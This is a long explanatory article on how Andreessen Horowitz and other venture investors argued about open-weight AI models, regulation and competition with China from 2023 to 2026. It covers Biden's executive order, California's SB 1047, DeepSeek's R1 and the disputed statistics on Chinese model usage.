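# Andreessen Horowitz and other venture investors on open AI models and competition with China

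## What open models are, and the case Andreessen made in 2023

Since 2023 the American venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) has argued that the United States should not restrict openly released AI models, and that restrictions would help China. Its partners have made the case in essays, podcasts, letters to governments and statements to the US Senate. Other technology investors have added to the argument, and some have disagreed with it. It has changed considerably since Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the firm, published the first version in June 2023. At that point, his arguments about openness and China were still separate.

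### Weights, and who holds them

A language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, is a very long list of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model gets good at predicting the next piece of text. To answer a question, a computer turns the words into numbers, multiplies those by the weights through many layers, and produces a score for each word that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Everything the model learned is stored in the weights, so anyone who has them and suitable hardware can run the model. Others have to use it through someone who can.

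With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers or a partner's, and everyone else uses the model over the internet. The developer can monitor use, refuse a customer, block a country or withdraw the model. A closed model can still be free to use, as Microsoft's Bing and Google's Bard were in 2023.

The developer of an open-weight model posts the weights for anyone to download, run and modify. Meta's Llama models are a well-known American example. Users can also fine-tune these models, which means training them a bit further to suit a task or change how they behave, including by removing the developer's safeguards. Investors usually call such models "open source", which is a little generous. a16z's *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* defines open-source software by the four freedoms to use, study, modify and share it. People can only partly study a model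 from its weights, because they can't rebuild it without the training code and a good account of the data.

Nobody can take back a release, either. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes and fits on a pocket drive. Each copy works as well as the original and never needs to contact the developer, so the developer can't switch it off. A licence can forbid use in a particular country, but it binds only people a court can reach, and a block on downloads fails as soon as someone it doesn't cover reposts the file. In practice, releasing a model to Americans means releasing it to Chinese companies and the Chinese army too.

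### The firm and its spokesmen

A16z invests other people's money in start-ups and keeps a share of the gains, so it has a stake in how governments treat AI companies. Its best-known voice is Andreessen, who as a student led the team that built Mosaic, the first easy-to-use graphical web browser to run on many kinds of computer, and later co-founded Netscape (Wladawsky-Berger, 2023). By April 2026 the firm's other founder, Ben Horowitz, was saying that Chinese developers had come to dominate open models because American models were closed (a16z, *Ben Horowitz*, 2026). Martin Casado, a general partner, warned the Senate about "doomerism" in *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023). Anjney Midha wrote on the subject as a general partner, Jai Ramaswamy as the firm's chief legal and policy officer, and Matt Perault as its head of AI policy. The firm attaches a notice to its posts and podcasts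 that the views are those of the individuals quoted, so "a16z argues" often means that one of these people does.

### The June 2023 essay

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay of about 7,000 words that a16z published in June 2023, Andreessen discusses five fears about AI. He rejects four of them (that AI will kill everyone, ruin society, take all the jobs or bring crippling inequality) and accepts the fifth, that it will help bad people do bad things. Most of the essay concerns neither openness nor China.

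Andreessen brings up open models in his answer to that fifth fear. Plutonium is hard to get, he writes, but AI is "math and code". Free courses teach people how to build it, open-source versions multiply by the day, and only a world government watching every computer could stop them. He would rather prosecute the crimes, which existing laws already cover, and use AI for defence. He is arguing that restriction is futile, which would apply equally to French or Chinese models. But his argument supports a narrower conclusion than he wants. Know-how was widely available in 2023, but the most capable models need enormous numbers of scarce chips, and a rule aimed at the few companies that can afford them would not require monitoring every computer. Andreessen knew about the scarcity. In an interview that same month, he joked about a hostile baby AI whose plan for world conquest fails because the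 chipmaker Nvidia has sold out.

Andreessen gives more space to his warning about a cartel. He borrows an old idea from economics, that campaigns for regulation bring together "Baptists" and "Bootleggers". According to Fortune's (2023) summary of his argument, the Baptists of the Prohibition era sincerely believed that alcohol was ruining America, while the bootleggers stood to get rich selling it illegally. His modern example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress meant to deal with banks that were "too big to fail". By his account, those banks came out of it much larger. He expects AI rules to shelter the biggest AI companies from competition in the same way, which economists call regulatory capture.

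If he is right, open models would suffer most. A company that charges for each use can spread the cost of licences and audits over its customers, but one that gives its weights away has no such income. A rule that makes developers responsible for what users do is also much harder on a developer who can't see what those users are doing. Still, the cartel argument gives no reason to object to a rule that small developers could meet cheaply.

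Andreessen discusses China near the end of the essay, in a passage that doesn't mention open models. He writes that "the single greatest risk of AI is that China wins global AI dominance" and the West does not. His reason is that the Chinese Communist Party sees AI as a tool for controlling its population and intends to export it through 5G networks, Belt and Road loans and consumer apps such as TikTok. He proposes the approach Ronald Reagan took to the Soviet Union, "We win, they lose", and warns that "ungrounded panics" would put the United States at a disadvantage.

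The plan that closes the essay keeps the subjects apart as well. It has five points:

- Big AI companies should build as fast as they can, without government protection from competitors.
- Start-ups should have the same freedom, with neither obstacles nor government help.
- Open-source AI should spread freely, with "no regulatory barriers to open source whatsoever".
- Governments and companies should work together on using AI for defence, and on problems such as disease and malnutrition.
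- The private sector, scientists and governments should together drive Western AI to global dominance, "including ultimately inside China itself".

He supports the third point by saying that students all over the world can learn from open models, and that AI will reach everyone who can benefit "no matter who they are". Read literally, that includes people in China. In the fifth point, he does not say whether the AI that is to dominate should be open or closed.

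### The Senate statement

Andreessen also argued for openness in a written statement on 24 October 2023 to the AI Insight Forum, a series of closed meetings that Senator Chuck Schumer convened to inform Congress about AI. He said that outside scrutiny makes models more secure, that openness gives more people and companies access to the technology, and that it lets academic researchers work on it. These reasons concern competition and safety, and none of them depends on concern about China.

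The argument about scrutiny comes from ordinary software, where it has a good record, but only part of it applies to models. Programmers can't read 70 billion weights line by line as they can source code, though they can test a model far more thoroughly when they have a copy than when they can only send it questions. A developer who learns of a flaw can publish a better version but can't replace the copies people have already downloaded.

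Andreessen warned that regulation would slow American companies in the contest with China for "hard power" and "soft power". He had used the same terms that month in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, where hard power means military strength, soft power means cultural strength, and both come from technological strength. The political scientist Daniel Drezner, in *Regarding "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto"*, found that passage true but hardly new, since *Foreign Affairs* had printed similar arguments for a century. The reasoning has little to do with openness, since OpenAI could have used it to ask for lighter rules on models whose weights it never meant to release.

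The statement and the essay both argue that openness is good because it spreads power and exposes flaws, and that beating China is urgent, so Washington should not slow American companies down. These two arguments are easy to mistake for one because both oppose regulation.

### What it would take to join them

The claim that a16z's partners came to make later is stronger, namely that openness is itself America's edge over China. To get there from the 2023 material, one needs at least these premises:

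1. It matters a great deal whether the United States or China leads in AI.
2. Open release makes American AI better, or spreads it further, than closed development would.
3. The United States gains more from this than China gains from the same models.

Such an edge justifies "no regulatory barriers whatsoever" only under a fourth assumption, that even a mild rule, such as requiring a test for dangerous abilities before release, would lose much of the gain.

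Andreessen argued for the first premise at length and for parts of the second. The third is the difficult one, because China can download an American open model as easily as anyone. What matters in a race is the gap between the two countries, which stays the same if a release improves both countries' AI equally and shrinks if it helps the trailing country more. Ordinarily, one would expect the gap to shrink when the leader gives its work away.

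Within weeks of the essay, Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, asked Andreessen whether arguing for open models was in tension with competing with China (*An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI and How You Change the World*). Andreessen answered that Chinese espionage was so good that he assumed China got "nightly updates of everything anyway". He also assumed that every lab was thoroughly penetrated, perhaps by someone on the cleaning staff with a USB drive. In support, he cited only China's general record of stealing American technology. In March 2024 he was still worrying in public about how badly American labs guarded their work, as Fortune (2024) reported.

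If China already steals the labs' work every night, as Andreessen assumes, a release gives it nothing new, and the United States loses nothing by it. But that assumption weakens the rest of his case. He urges America to win the race for "technological superiority", which would be hard to maintain over a rival that receives its work every night. The thefts could equally be a reason to improve the labs' security rather than stop guarding them. Theft by a state also spreads the weights less widely than publication, which makes them available to every Chinese start-up and university at once.

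Andreessen was slightly more hopeful about export controls on hardware. Advanced chips depend on a supply chain of very specialised machines, and he told Thompson that if the controls could keep China five years behind, "fair enough". He doubted they would work permanently, noting that Russia kept selling oil despite an embargo.

The third premise can also be defended if the contest is over whose AI the rest of the world uses. Andreessen came close to this argument that summer but didn't apply it to open models. In Mollman (2023), *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. 'go very differently'*, he describes China pitching surveillance technology to presidents and prime ministers as a way to control their populations. In Shin (2023), *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says A.I. could eliminate the need for labor*, he says that the AI that spreads around the world can carry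 either American or authoritarian ideals. On that view, a free American model is a good export, and a Chinese company that builds on it is something like a customer. But anyone who downloads the weights can fine-tune the model to give different answers about Tiananmen Square, so the model may spread without American ideals.

### What critics made of it in 2023

Thompson, who mostly agreed with the essay, had added to his question that the China part felt like something that would "resonate in Washington". Andreessen didn't respond to that remark, but a few weeks later he said on Joe Rogan's podcast that officials who wanted to damage the technology companies would start saying those companies had to succeed once he mentioned China. This shows how useful the subject was to someone arguing against regulation, whatever its logical connection to open models, though it doesn't mean he was insincere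 about China.

The humanities scholar Alan Jacobs, who annotated the essay page by page, was harsher. He read the China passage as a proposal to thwart Chinese plans in a way that would also enrich Andreessen and people like him, and suggested thwarting the plans without enriching them. He also noted that Andreessen, despite his hostility to government interference, wanted government deeply involved in cyberdefence and biological defence. Jacobs suspected that Andreessen welcomed the state as long as it paid and did not regulate. Thompson had raised the matter of self-interest more gently, saying that venture capitalists on podcasts tend to promote their own investments. Andreessen joked that Thompson's other guests of course never did such a thing. Andreessen's self-interest is a reason to check his premises, but it doesn't determine whether any of them is false.

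Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) raised a more substantial objection, though not in reply to Andreessen. Toner argued in *Foreign Affairs* that fears of regulation letting China overtake the United States were overblown. According to the summary in CSET's *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, she held that Chinese AI lagged behind and that Chinese language models relied heavily on American research and technology. If so, the United States had more room to regulate than Andreessen allowed. But that dependence also makes Thompson's question more pressing, because a rival that builds on American work gains the most when Americans publish it.

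## Letters against restrictions, and whether secrecy would stop China, 2023 to 2024

On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI that affected open models. It required companies that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic) to tell the government about the training, who held the weights and the results of safety tests. It also gave the Commerce Department 270 days to study models whose weights anyone can download and recommend what to do about them.

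### The letter to Biden and the evidence to the Lords

Within days a16z published an open letter to Biden. Andreessen and Horowitz signed it, as did Yann LeCun, then head of Meta's AI research, the programmer John Carmack and the economist Tyler Cowen. They objected that the order defined a "dual-use foundation model", roughly a model powerful enough to threaten national security, too broadly. Small companies and open-source developers, they argued, would face reporting duties that only large companies could manage. The letter applied Andreessen's cartel argument from June to a specific rule. Horowitz made the argument again in February 2024, telling Axios (2024) that parts of the order, including its approach to open-source software, were "stunningly obviously regulatory capture".

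The definition was broad, but the reporting threshold of 10^26 operations was high. Even in July 2024, no publicly released model had reached it, according to Scott Wiener, a California state senator who used the same number in his own bill. The Commerce Department could change the threshold later, so the signatories had some reason to worry about future changes, but less reason to worry about the existing level.

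Andreessen Horowitz submitted *written evidence on Large Language Models* to an inquiry by the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee. The Lords had no bill for the firm to oppose, and it argued against "overbearing regulations" in general. It said that universities can't afford to train large models, so academics need open ones to take part in developing the technology. In a separate passage, it warned that heavy rules would cede Western leadership to China. That passage opens by calling America's AI leadership crucial, which is an odd emphasis in a submission to the British Parliament, and the firm may have reused text it had written for Washington. The submission made the case for openness alongside the warning about China, as Andreessen's essay and Senate statement had.

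In a February 2024 report, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee warned of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture and thought the British government was too focused on a narrow view of AI safety, according to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024). This was close to a16z's position, though the committee may well have got it from other witnesses.

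### The "black box" claim

Advocates of safety rules often point out that AI models are "black boxes" whose reasoning nobody can follow. In both texts, the firm also falsely told the governments that recent advances had "resolved this issue, thereby ensuring the integrity of open-source code models".

Nobody had resolved the problem. Anyone who holds a model's weights can read every number in it, but researchers can explain only a small part of those numbers. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's work on the problem, said that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known that the claim it had been resolved was false. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* quotes his remark. It is a web supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that argues against building superhuman AI. More than a year after the Biden letter, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*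 (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) catalogued what the field still could not do. Its contributors included researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

Casado, who had made the same claim to the Senate, later acknowledged when pressed that it wasn't true. Carmack said that he "hadn't proofread" the letter and that the statement was "clearly incorrect", but that he didn't care much about the issue. Lovely wrote in *Lies and deception*, a hostile article on a16z's lobbying, that Casado still had the claim pinned to the top of his Twitter profile months after retracting it.

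The claim mattered to the argument because people who could check a model's reasoning would have much less to fear from a downloaded copy. It is still true, though a weaker point, that outsiders can study an open model in ways they can't study a closed one. *If Anyone Builds It* describes an example from 2024. Researchers at Transluce, an independent lab, wanted to know why a small Llama model answered that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. They found strong activity in parts of the model associated with dates, Bible verses and the attacks of 11 September. When they suppressed the activity for dates and verses, the model got the answer right. They could do this because Meta had released the model's weights. But they had explained only one mistake in one small model, which falls far short of ensuring a model's integrity.

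### SB 1047 and the problem of modified copies

Wiener introduced his bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the version that passed in August, was meant to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure. It applied to any "covered model", defined as one trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing. A company became the developer of a new covered model if it fine-tuned an existing one with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million.

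Below the fine-tuning threshold, the original developer remained responsible. Suppose that Meta trains a covered model and posts the weights, and a stranger spends a few thousand dollars on removing its safeguards. The stranger has done too little fine-tuning to count as a developer. The altered model is a "covered model derivative" of Meta's, and so is every unaltered copy. The final text, as given in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), put several duties on Meta that extended to these copies:

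- Before training, it had to plan tests of whether derivatives would pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm.
- Before release, it had to take reasonable care to add safeguards that would stop derivatives from causing such harm.
- It had to ensure, as far as reasonably possible, that people could trace a derivative's actions back to it.
- It could not release the model at all if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm.

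The developer of a closed model can meet these duties by watching how customers use it and cutting some of them off. The developer of an open model can run the tests before release, including on copies with the safeguards removed, but can do little afterwards. Downloaders can strip out the safeguards and any tracing marks, and they don't report back. The bill required only "reasonable care", so a court might have accepted thorough testing as enough. But if the tests showed that a model could help someone build a weapon once its safeguards were gone, the bill would in effect have forbidden releasing the weights while still allowing a closed service. To that extent a16z was right that the bill favoured closed models. Whether this was a flaw depends on whether one thinks anybody should publish such a model.

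a16z first attacked the bill in an open letter saying that it would "stifle open-source AI development", as Fortune (2024) reported. The start-up incubator Y Combinator organised a letter too. Wiener answered both firms on 1 July in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), and Jai Ramaswamy replied for a16z on 2 August. In that reply, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued that federal law already punishes bioweapons and large cyberattacks, that the bill burdened interstate commerce unconstitutionally, and that lawmakers should penalise bad conduct instead of regulating developers.

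The fiercest dispute was over the "kill switch", a requirement that developers be able to carry out a "full shutdown". MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* explains that supporters of open models feared only closed developers could do this. Wiener replied that he had never meant the requirement to apply to copies outside a developer's control, but the drafting was untidy. An amendment of 5 June exempted models that people obtained under a standard open licence. Later that month the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) considered a new definition that covered "a covered model" and all derivatives "controlled by a developer". Ramaswamy pointed out that the qualifier was missing after "a covered model" and concluded that developers would have to shut down models they no longer held. But the same draft treated an unmodified copy as a derivative,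 so a copy on somebody else's computer was exempt unless the developer controlled it. The final bill applied the qualifier to both covered models and derivatives.

Two errors weakened Ramaswamy's argument about start-ups. He wrote that at least three existing models, including Llama 3.1 405B, already exceeded the threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. But that threshold applied to fine-tuning a covered model, and the three models had used their operations for training from scratch, for which the threshold was more than three times higher. He also wrote that the law would apply to anyone who modified a covered model "in any way", but the bill's definition of a developer contradicts this.

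He had a good point about growth. By his figures, the computing used to train AI models was increasing 4.1-fold a year, and on that trend a successor to Llama 3.1 405B would have passed 10^26 operations within about a year. The law would then have affected start-ups indirectly if Meta had decided that giving its next model away was too risky.

Other claims on the investors' side were exaggerated. Y Combinator warned in its letter that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. Wiener pointed out that perjury requires a knowing lie, not an honest mistake. Ramaswamy had a better objection, that frightened executives would protect themselves by listing every imaginable danger, which would make the filings useless. The final bill dropped the perjury clause. Lovely also accuses a16z of claiming that developers would have to prove their models "can't possibly" be dangerous, and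 says the bill only ever required "reasonable assurance". This is nearly right, but the California Legislature's marked-up draft of 5 June shows that an earlier version required developers who wanted an exemption to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability.

Ramaswamy argued that Chinese companies were "rapidly catching up", which made this the worst time for new burdens, and that developers might leave California for other states or countries, including China. Wiener had already argued in the July letter that moving would not help, because the bill applied to anyone doing business in the state, and that the large labs had promised the White House to do such testing anyway. The bill would not have covered a Chinese developer with no business in California, so it could have put those it did cover at some disadvantage. How much depended on the cost of testing beyond what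 the labs already did, which Ramaswamy did not estimate. His section on open models praises them for transparency, competition and lower barriers to entry, but doesn't mention China.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, as the law firm Foley (2024) reports. In his veto message, he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. This differed from a16z's argument, since it points towards covering more models. By December, Casado wanted to step back from the debate, according to Brice (2024) in *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation conversation anymore*.

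### Khosla, Andreessen and the Manhattan Project

Vinod Khosla and Andreessen tied the debate over openness to competition with China in a quarrel in March 2024, just after Elon Musk sued OpenAI, accusing it of abandoning its founding mission. Khosla, one of OpenAI's earliest investors, defended the company's decision to publish less of its research and asked Andreessen whether he would have open-sourced the Manhattan Project. Khosla wrote that America was in an economic and technological war with China and had to win it in AI.

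Andreessen took the comparison literally. He noted that Soviet spies got into Los Alamos and that American AI labs were far easier to enter, calling them the "security equivalent of Swiss cheese". "The conclusion is obvious: OpenAI must be immediately nationalized," he wrote, as quoted in *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the 'security equivalent of swiss cheese'* (Hetzner, 2024). He soon made clear that he didn't want this. His point was that if AI really were like the atomic bomb, no private start-up could be trusted with it and the state would have to take over. Khosla presumably didn't want that either, so by this argument he should stop making the comparison. But nationalisation isn't the only way to secure a start-up, since private defence contractors build secret weapons under government security rules.

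Set out in full, the argument about secrecy runs like this:

1. American labs can't keep their work secret from China.
2. Closing American models therefore denies China little.
3. Closing them costs American start-ups and researchers a great deal.
4. So closing them hurts America more than it hurts China.

Andreessen had stated the first premise to Thompson in 2023, when responding to nearly the same worry. With the third premise, about the harm to Americans, the argument becomes a reason to prefer open release rather than just tolerate it.

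The first premise has some support. Two days after Hetzner's story appeared, federal prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with stealing more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI computing systems while secretly working with Chinese companies. A jury convicted Ding in January 2026. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, lists 38 distinct ways to steal a lab's model weights.

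But Ding's case also shows how theft differs from downloading released weights. The copying took about a year and led to a conviction that can carry a prison sentence, and the files described chips and data centres, not a finished model. A thief gets only what the stolen account can reach, often without the people who know how to use it. A Chinese company can openly build a product on released weights the same day, but doing so with stolen weights would invite lawsuits and sanctions.

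"Can't" is also too strong. Andreessen was describing how well labs guarded their work in 2024, and security can improve. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter protections for its newest model, including limits on how quickly data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because weights are very large files, these limits make them much slower to steal and give staff more time to notice. Anthropic did not promise that the measures would stop a determined attack by a capable state. So the premise may still hold for the best Chinese spies, but it becomes less true of everyone else, who would also get the weights in an open release.

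The third premise is the strongest of the four. The point in the Lords evidence that universities can't afford to train large models is hard to dispute, and start-ups are in much the same position. The premise is most persuasive as an argument against a ban on open release, and much less so against a reporting rule like the one in Biden's order, which left companies free to publish their weights.

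### What Chinese researchers did with Llama

Chinese developers did use what Meta released. In November 2023, developers noticed that Yi-34B, a model from Kai-Fu Lee's Beijing start-up 01.AI, followed Llama's architecture. 01.AI had trained its own weights, but borrowing the published design saved it some work and made its model compatible with existing tools.

On 1 November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had built a military tool called ChatBIT on a Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights. Some of the researchers worked at the Academy of Military Science, the People's Liberation Army's main research body. They had fine-tuned the model on about 100,000 records of military dialogue to process intelligence and answer questions for military use. Reuters also found that two researchers at a state-owned aviation company had used Llama 2 in work on jamming strategies for electronic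 warfare.

Meta replied that its licence forbade military use, so any use by the Chinese army was unauthorised. That is true but makes little difference, because Meta had no practical way to enforce the licence against the Academy of Military Science. Meta also called a single, outdated version of an American model irrelevant when China was spending so heavily on its own AI. This argument is more persuasive, because Llama 2 was more than a year old, 100,000 records is a small dataset, and nobody has shown that the army put ChatBIT to use. A few days later Meta opened Llama to American defence agencies and their contractors.

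Khosla could cite the episode as evidence that open release had helped the Chinese army directly, however modestly. It also casts doubt on Andreessen's assumption in 2023 that China received "nightly updates" of everything in American labs. If it did, it's strange that researchers at its leading military institute were working with an old 13-billion-weight model anyone could download. The simpler explanation is that closed models were closed to these researchers, at least, though Chinese intelligence may have had something better and kept it from them.

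### The government's test

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, was responsible for the study that Biden had ordered. a16z sent the agency comments in March 2024 asking for restraint. The Open Source Initiative's *Letter to U.S. Commerce Secretary Raimondo urging protection of openness and transparency* describes a letter, drafted by Mozilla and the Center for Democracy & Technology, that also urged great caution about regulating the publication of open models.

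The NTIA's report, published on 30 July 2024, based its analysis on marginal risk, the risk that releasing weights adds to what closed models and other existing tools already pose. For a biological weapon, for example, the test is how much further a person gets with the open model than with a search engine, a textbook or a closed model's service, not whether the open model can describe a dangerous step. Wiener's bill similarly did not count harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

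By this test the NTIA found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights, and also too little to rule out future restrictions. It recommended that the government collect evidence, watch for signs of danger and be ready to act. a16z could welcome the decision not to restrict open weights now, but leaving restrictions possible falls well short of "no regulatory barriers to open source whatsoever". Security Boulevard's *Why NTIA Support of Open-Source AI is Good for Security* (2024) went further than the agency, arguing that hiding AI models can't work as a defence because attackers find hidden things anyway. This is Andreessen's first premise applied to ordinary criminals instead of Chinese spies.

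Marginal risk also gives a better way to settle the Khosla dispute than either man used, which is to ask how much a given release adds to what China could already build, steal or rent. Llama 2 probably added very little by late 2024, but a model well ahead of anything in China could add a great deal, so no single answer applies to all open models.

The Commerce Department came close to that view in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which mainly covered chip exports, for the first time required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations. The rule exempted open-weight models, and also closed models less powerful than the best open one, since restricting them would achieve little when people could download a better model for free. The department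 judged that the benefits of open release outweighed the risks for the time being.

The rule required a company to get a licence to send its best weights to a data centre in many foreign countries, but not to post them on the internet. This makes sense if labs can keep at least some secrets, so that closed weights are worth protecting, and if open release is tolerable as long as open models trail closed ones. That position rejects Andreessen's first premise but accepts much of his conclusion. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to start complying.

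## DeepSeek and the claim that China leads in open models, 2025 to spring 2026

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a company that grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, released R1, an open-weight reasoning model. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. R1 roughly matched o1, the reasoning model OpenAI was selling at the time, on tests of mathematics and programming. DeepSeek let users see R1's reasoning, published a paper on the training method and let anyone use, change or resell the model, while OpenAI kept o1's weights private and hid most of its reasoning.

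DeepSeek released R1 on the day of Donald Trump's inauguration, and some Americans thought the timing was a deliberate snub. According to *China's Structural Advantage in Open Source AI*, it mattered more to the engineers to finish before the Chinese New Year holiday a week later.

The low reported cost of training DeepSeek's model alarmed the stock market. Sinofsky and Casado (2025), in *DeepSeek*, an a16z podcast, discussed an "alleged $5.6m cost". DeepSeek had given that figure for only the final training run of V3, the model it turned into R1, and had left out salaries, earlier experiments and chip purchases. Nvidia still lost nearly $600 billion of its market value on 27 January, as shareholders wondered whether AI companies would need so many chips. The companies did need them, and a year later Siegler (2026), in *DeepSought*, called the episode "more of a hiccup".

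### A gift and a Sputnik

Andreessen called R1 "a profound gift to the world" on 24 January. Two days later he wrote, "Deepseek R1 is AI's Sputnik moment", a post quoted in *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik moment’* (Hetzner, 2025). Sputnik was the Soviet satellite whose launch in 1957 frightened the United States into spending heavily on science. Unlike the plans for Sputnik, R1 was available for any American company to download. Both descriptions fit, because R1 was good for people who use models and bad for Americans who hoped to supply them.

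In *Why DeepSeek Is a Gift to the American People*, his partner Alex Rampell (2025) enjoyed the irony that Americans had worried China would copy their open models, and now every American company wanted to copy a Chinese one. He thought R1 confirmed how "counterproductive" President Biden's policy had been, and said that Biden's executive order had sought to "bar open source". The order had in fact asked for reports and a study, not a ban.

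But R1 did help a16z's case in a way Rampell only hinted at. In 2023, that case relied on a premise that was hard to defend, that America gains more from an open American model than China does. Once Chinese companies had open models as good as any American one, another open American model of the same quality would give them little they lacked, though a much better one would still help them.

a16z's summary of Horowitz's podcast of 13 April 2026 described DeepSeek as "running inside every major US company and university lab", but gave no count. The summary also called secrecy a "delusion" on the grounds that Google and OpenAI employ so many Chinese nationals. Andreessen had already claimed that AI labs leak, but the summary gives a worse reason for believing it, since the nationality of a lab's staff doesn't show how much they leak.

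### From leaving open models alone to promoting them

Trump called DeepSeek a "wakeup call" and praised its openness. Kowatek's *How DeepSeek changed Silicon Valley’s AI landscape* notes that this closely matched a16z's position. It adds that Trump's senior policy adviser on AI, Sriram Krishnan, was a former a16z partner, and that the firm had invested heavily in Databricks, Mistral and Black Forest Labs, all prominent companies in open AI.

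In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, which included a section on encouraging open-source and open-weight AI. It called for leading American open models "founded on American values", for the geopolitical reason that such models could become the standard in business and research around the world. Developers would still decide whether to release their weights, while the government would improve access to computing for start-ups and academics and encourage small businesses to adopt open models. The plan adopted a16z's goal and its reasoning about China, but it was not a law and provided no funding. In August, Casado, Midha and Torenberg (2025) celebrated it in *The State of American AI Policy* as a turn from "pause AI" to "win the AI race".

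The tone was gloomier by October, when Midha told a conference in Riyadh that open-source AI was "really China's game right now" (Nolan, 2025, *Open-source AI is ‘China’s game right now’*). He credited the Action Plan with freeing American researchers and predicted a wave of American open-weight models within three to five months.

Ramaswamy and Perault wrote the fullest version of the new argument for a16z in April 2026. They want agencies to give open tools a fair chance in government purchasing and to publish their own AI tools. They also want public money for open-source research and a national institute that would offer start-ups and researchers low-cost computing. They ask lawmakers to "ban the bans", to punish people who misuse a model rather than the model's developer, and to keep open models exempt from export controls. In 2023 Andreessen had wanted start-ups to have neither obstacles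 nor government help, but his firm was now asking for quite a lot of help.

Their case for it depends on four claims:

1. Chinese models lead among developers who build on open models.
2. The supplier of those models shapes the values of whatever others build on them.
3. That position lasts, so the leader becomes the "default layer" of the world's AI.
4. Talk of restrictions helped put American open models behind, so official support can bring them back.

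### How far ahead China is

Ramaswamy and Perault write that 80% of developers building with open-source tools use Chinese ones. They name no study for this figure, but it matches a guess Casado made in August 2025, that when entrepreneurs pitched to a16z there was "an 80% chance they're using a Chinese open-source model". He meant only the 20 to 30% of applicants who used open models at all, so his guess implies a share of 16 to 24% among all applicants. One investor's impression of the start-ups that pitched to his firm is also weak evidence about developers in general.

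Their second figure is that Chinese open models accounted for as much as 30% of "all AI usage" in some weeks of 2025. It comes from *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by staff of a16z and OpenRouter, a company in which a16z has invested. OpenRouter passes customers' requests to more than 300 models and counts the tokens (words or pieces of words) each one handles. The weekly share of Chinese open models peaked at nearly 30%, but over the year to November 2025 it averaged 13.0%, slightly less than the 13.7% for open models from elsewhere. Closed models from outside China had about 70%.

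OpenRouter's data also doesn't cover "all AI". It leaves out people who use ChatGPT, companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, and anyone who runs a model on their own machines. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) decided against using the data because they found OpenRouter's users unrepresentative and its figures skewed towards models that are hard to get elsewhere.

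They instead used downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. So did *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), which is part of a project that campaigns for American open models. daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race* gives Hugging Face's own count. All of these counts put China ahead of the United States, but by very different margins.

| Source | What it counts | Period | China | Others |
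|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lambert and Brand | Downloads of about 1,500 language models | November 2023 to March 2026 | 1.15 billion | US 723 million |
| Lambert and Brand | New fine-tunes and adaptations, by origin of the base model | February 2026 | 70% | Europe 4% |
| daily.dev | Downloads from Hugging Face | February 2025 to February 2026 | 41% | US 36.5% |
| Longpre and colleagues | Downloads of new models of every kind, including image models | August 2024 to August 2025 | 17.1% | US 15.8%, unaffiliated users 33.8% |
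| Aubakirova and colleagues | Tokens on OpenRouter, closed models included | November 2024 to November 2025 | 13.0% (open models only) | Other open models 13.7% |

Much of the difference comes from how each group counts downloads. Longpre and colleagues allow one download per user per day and credit a modified model to whoever uploaded it, so if a third party uploads a compressed copy of Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, Alibaba gets no credit for that copy's downloads. Lambert and Brand count nearly every request for a file, including those from automated software tests, which tend to use small models. Six small Qwen models had as many downloads in February 2026 as all the models from six companies, including OpenAI and Nvidia. However, a bank that downloads a model once and runs it for a year adds only one download.

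Fine-tuning is probably the best evidence for what Ramaswamy and Perault mean by a foundation, because a person who fine-tunes a model is building on it. Qwen alone accounted for 69% of new fine-tunes and adaptations by February 2026, up from 1% two years earlier. So the first claim is right about open models, even though the numbers in the essay are poor. Chinese models' share of OpenRouter traffic has also since passed the essay's numbers. *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run *Global Times*, reports that Chinese models handled half of all OpenRouter tokens in a week of October 2026.

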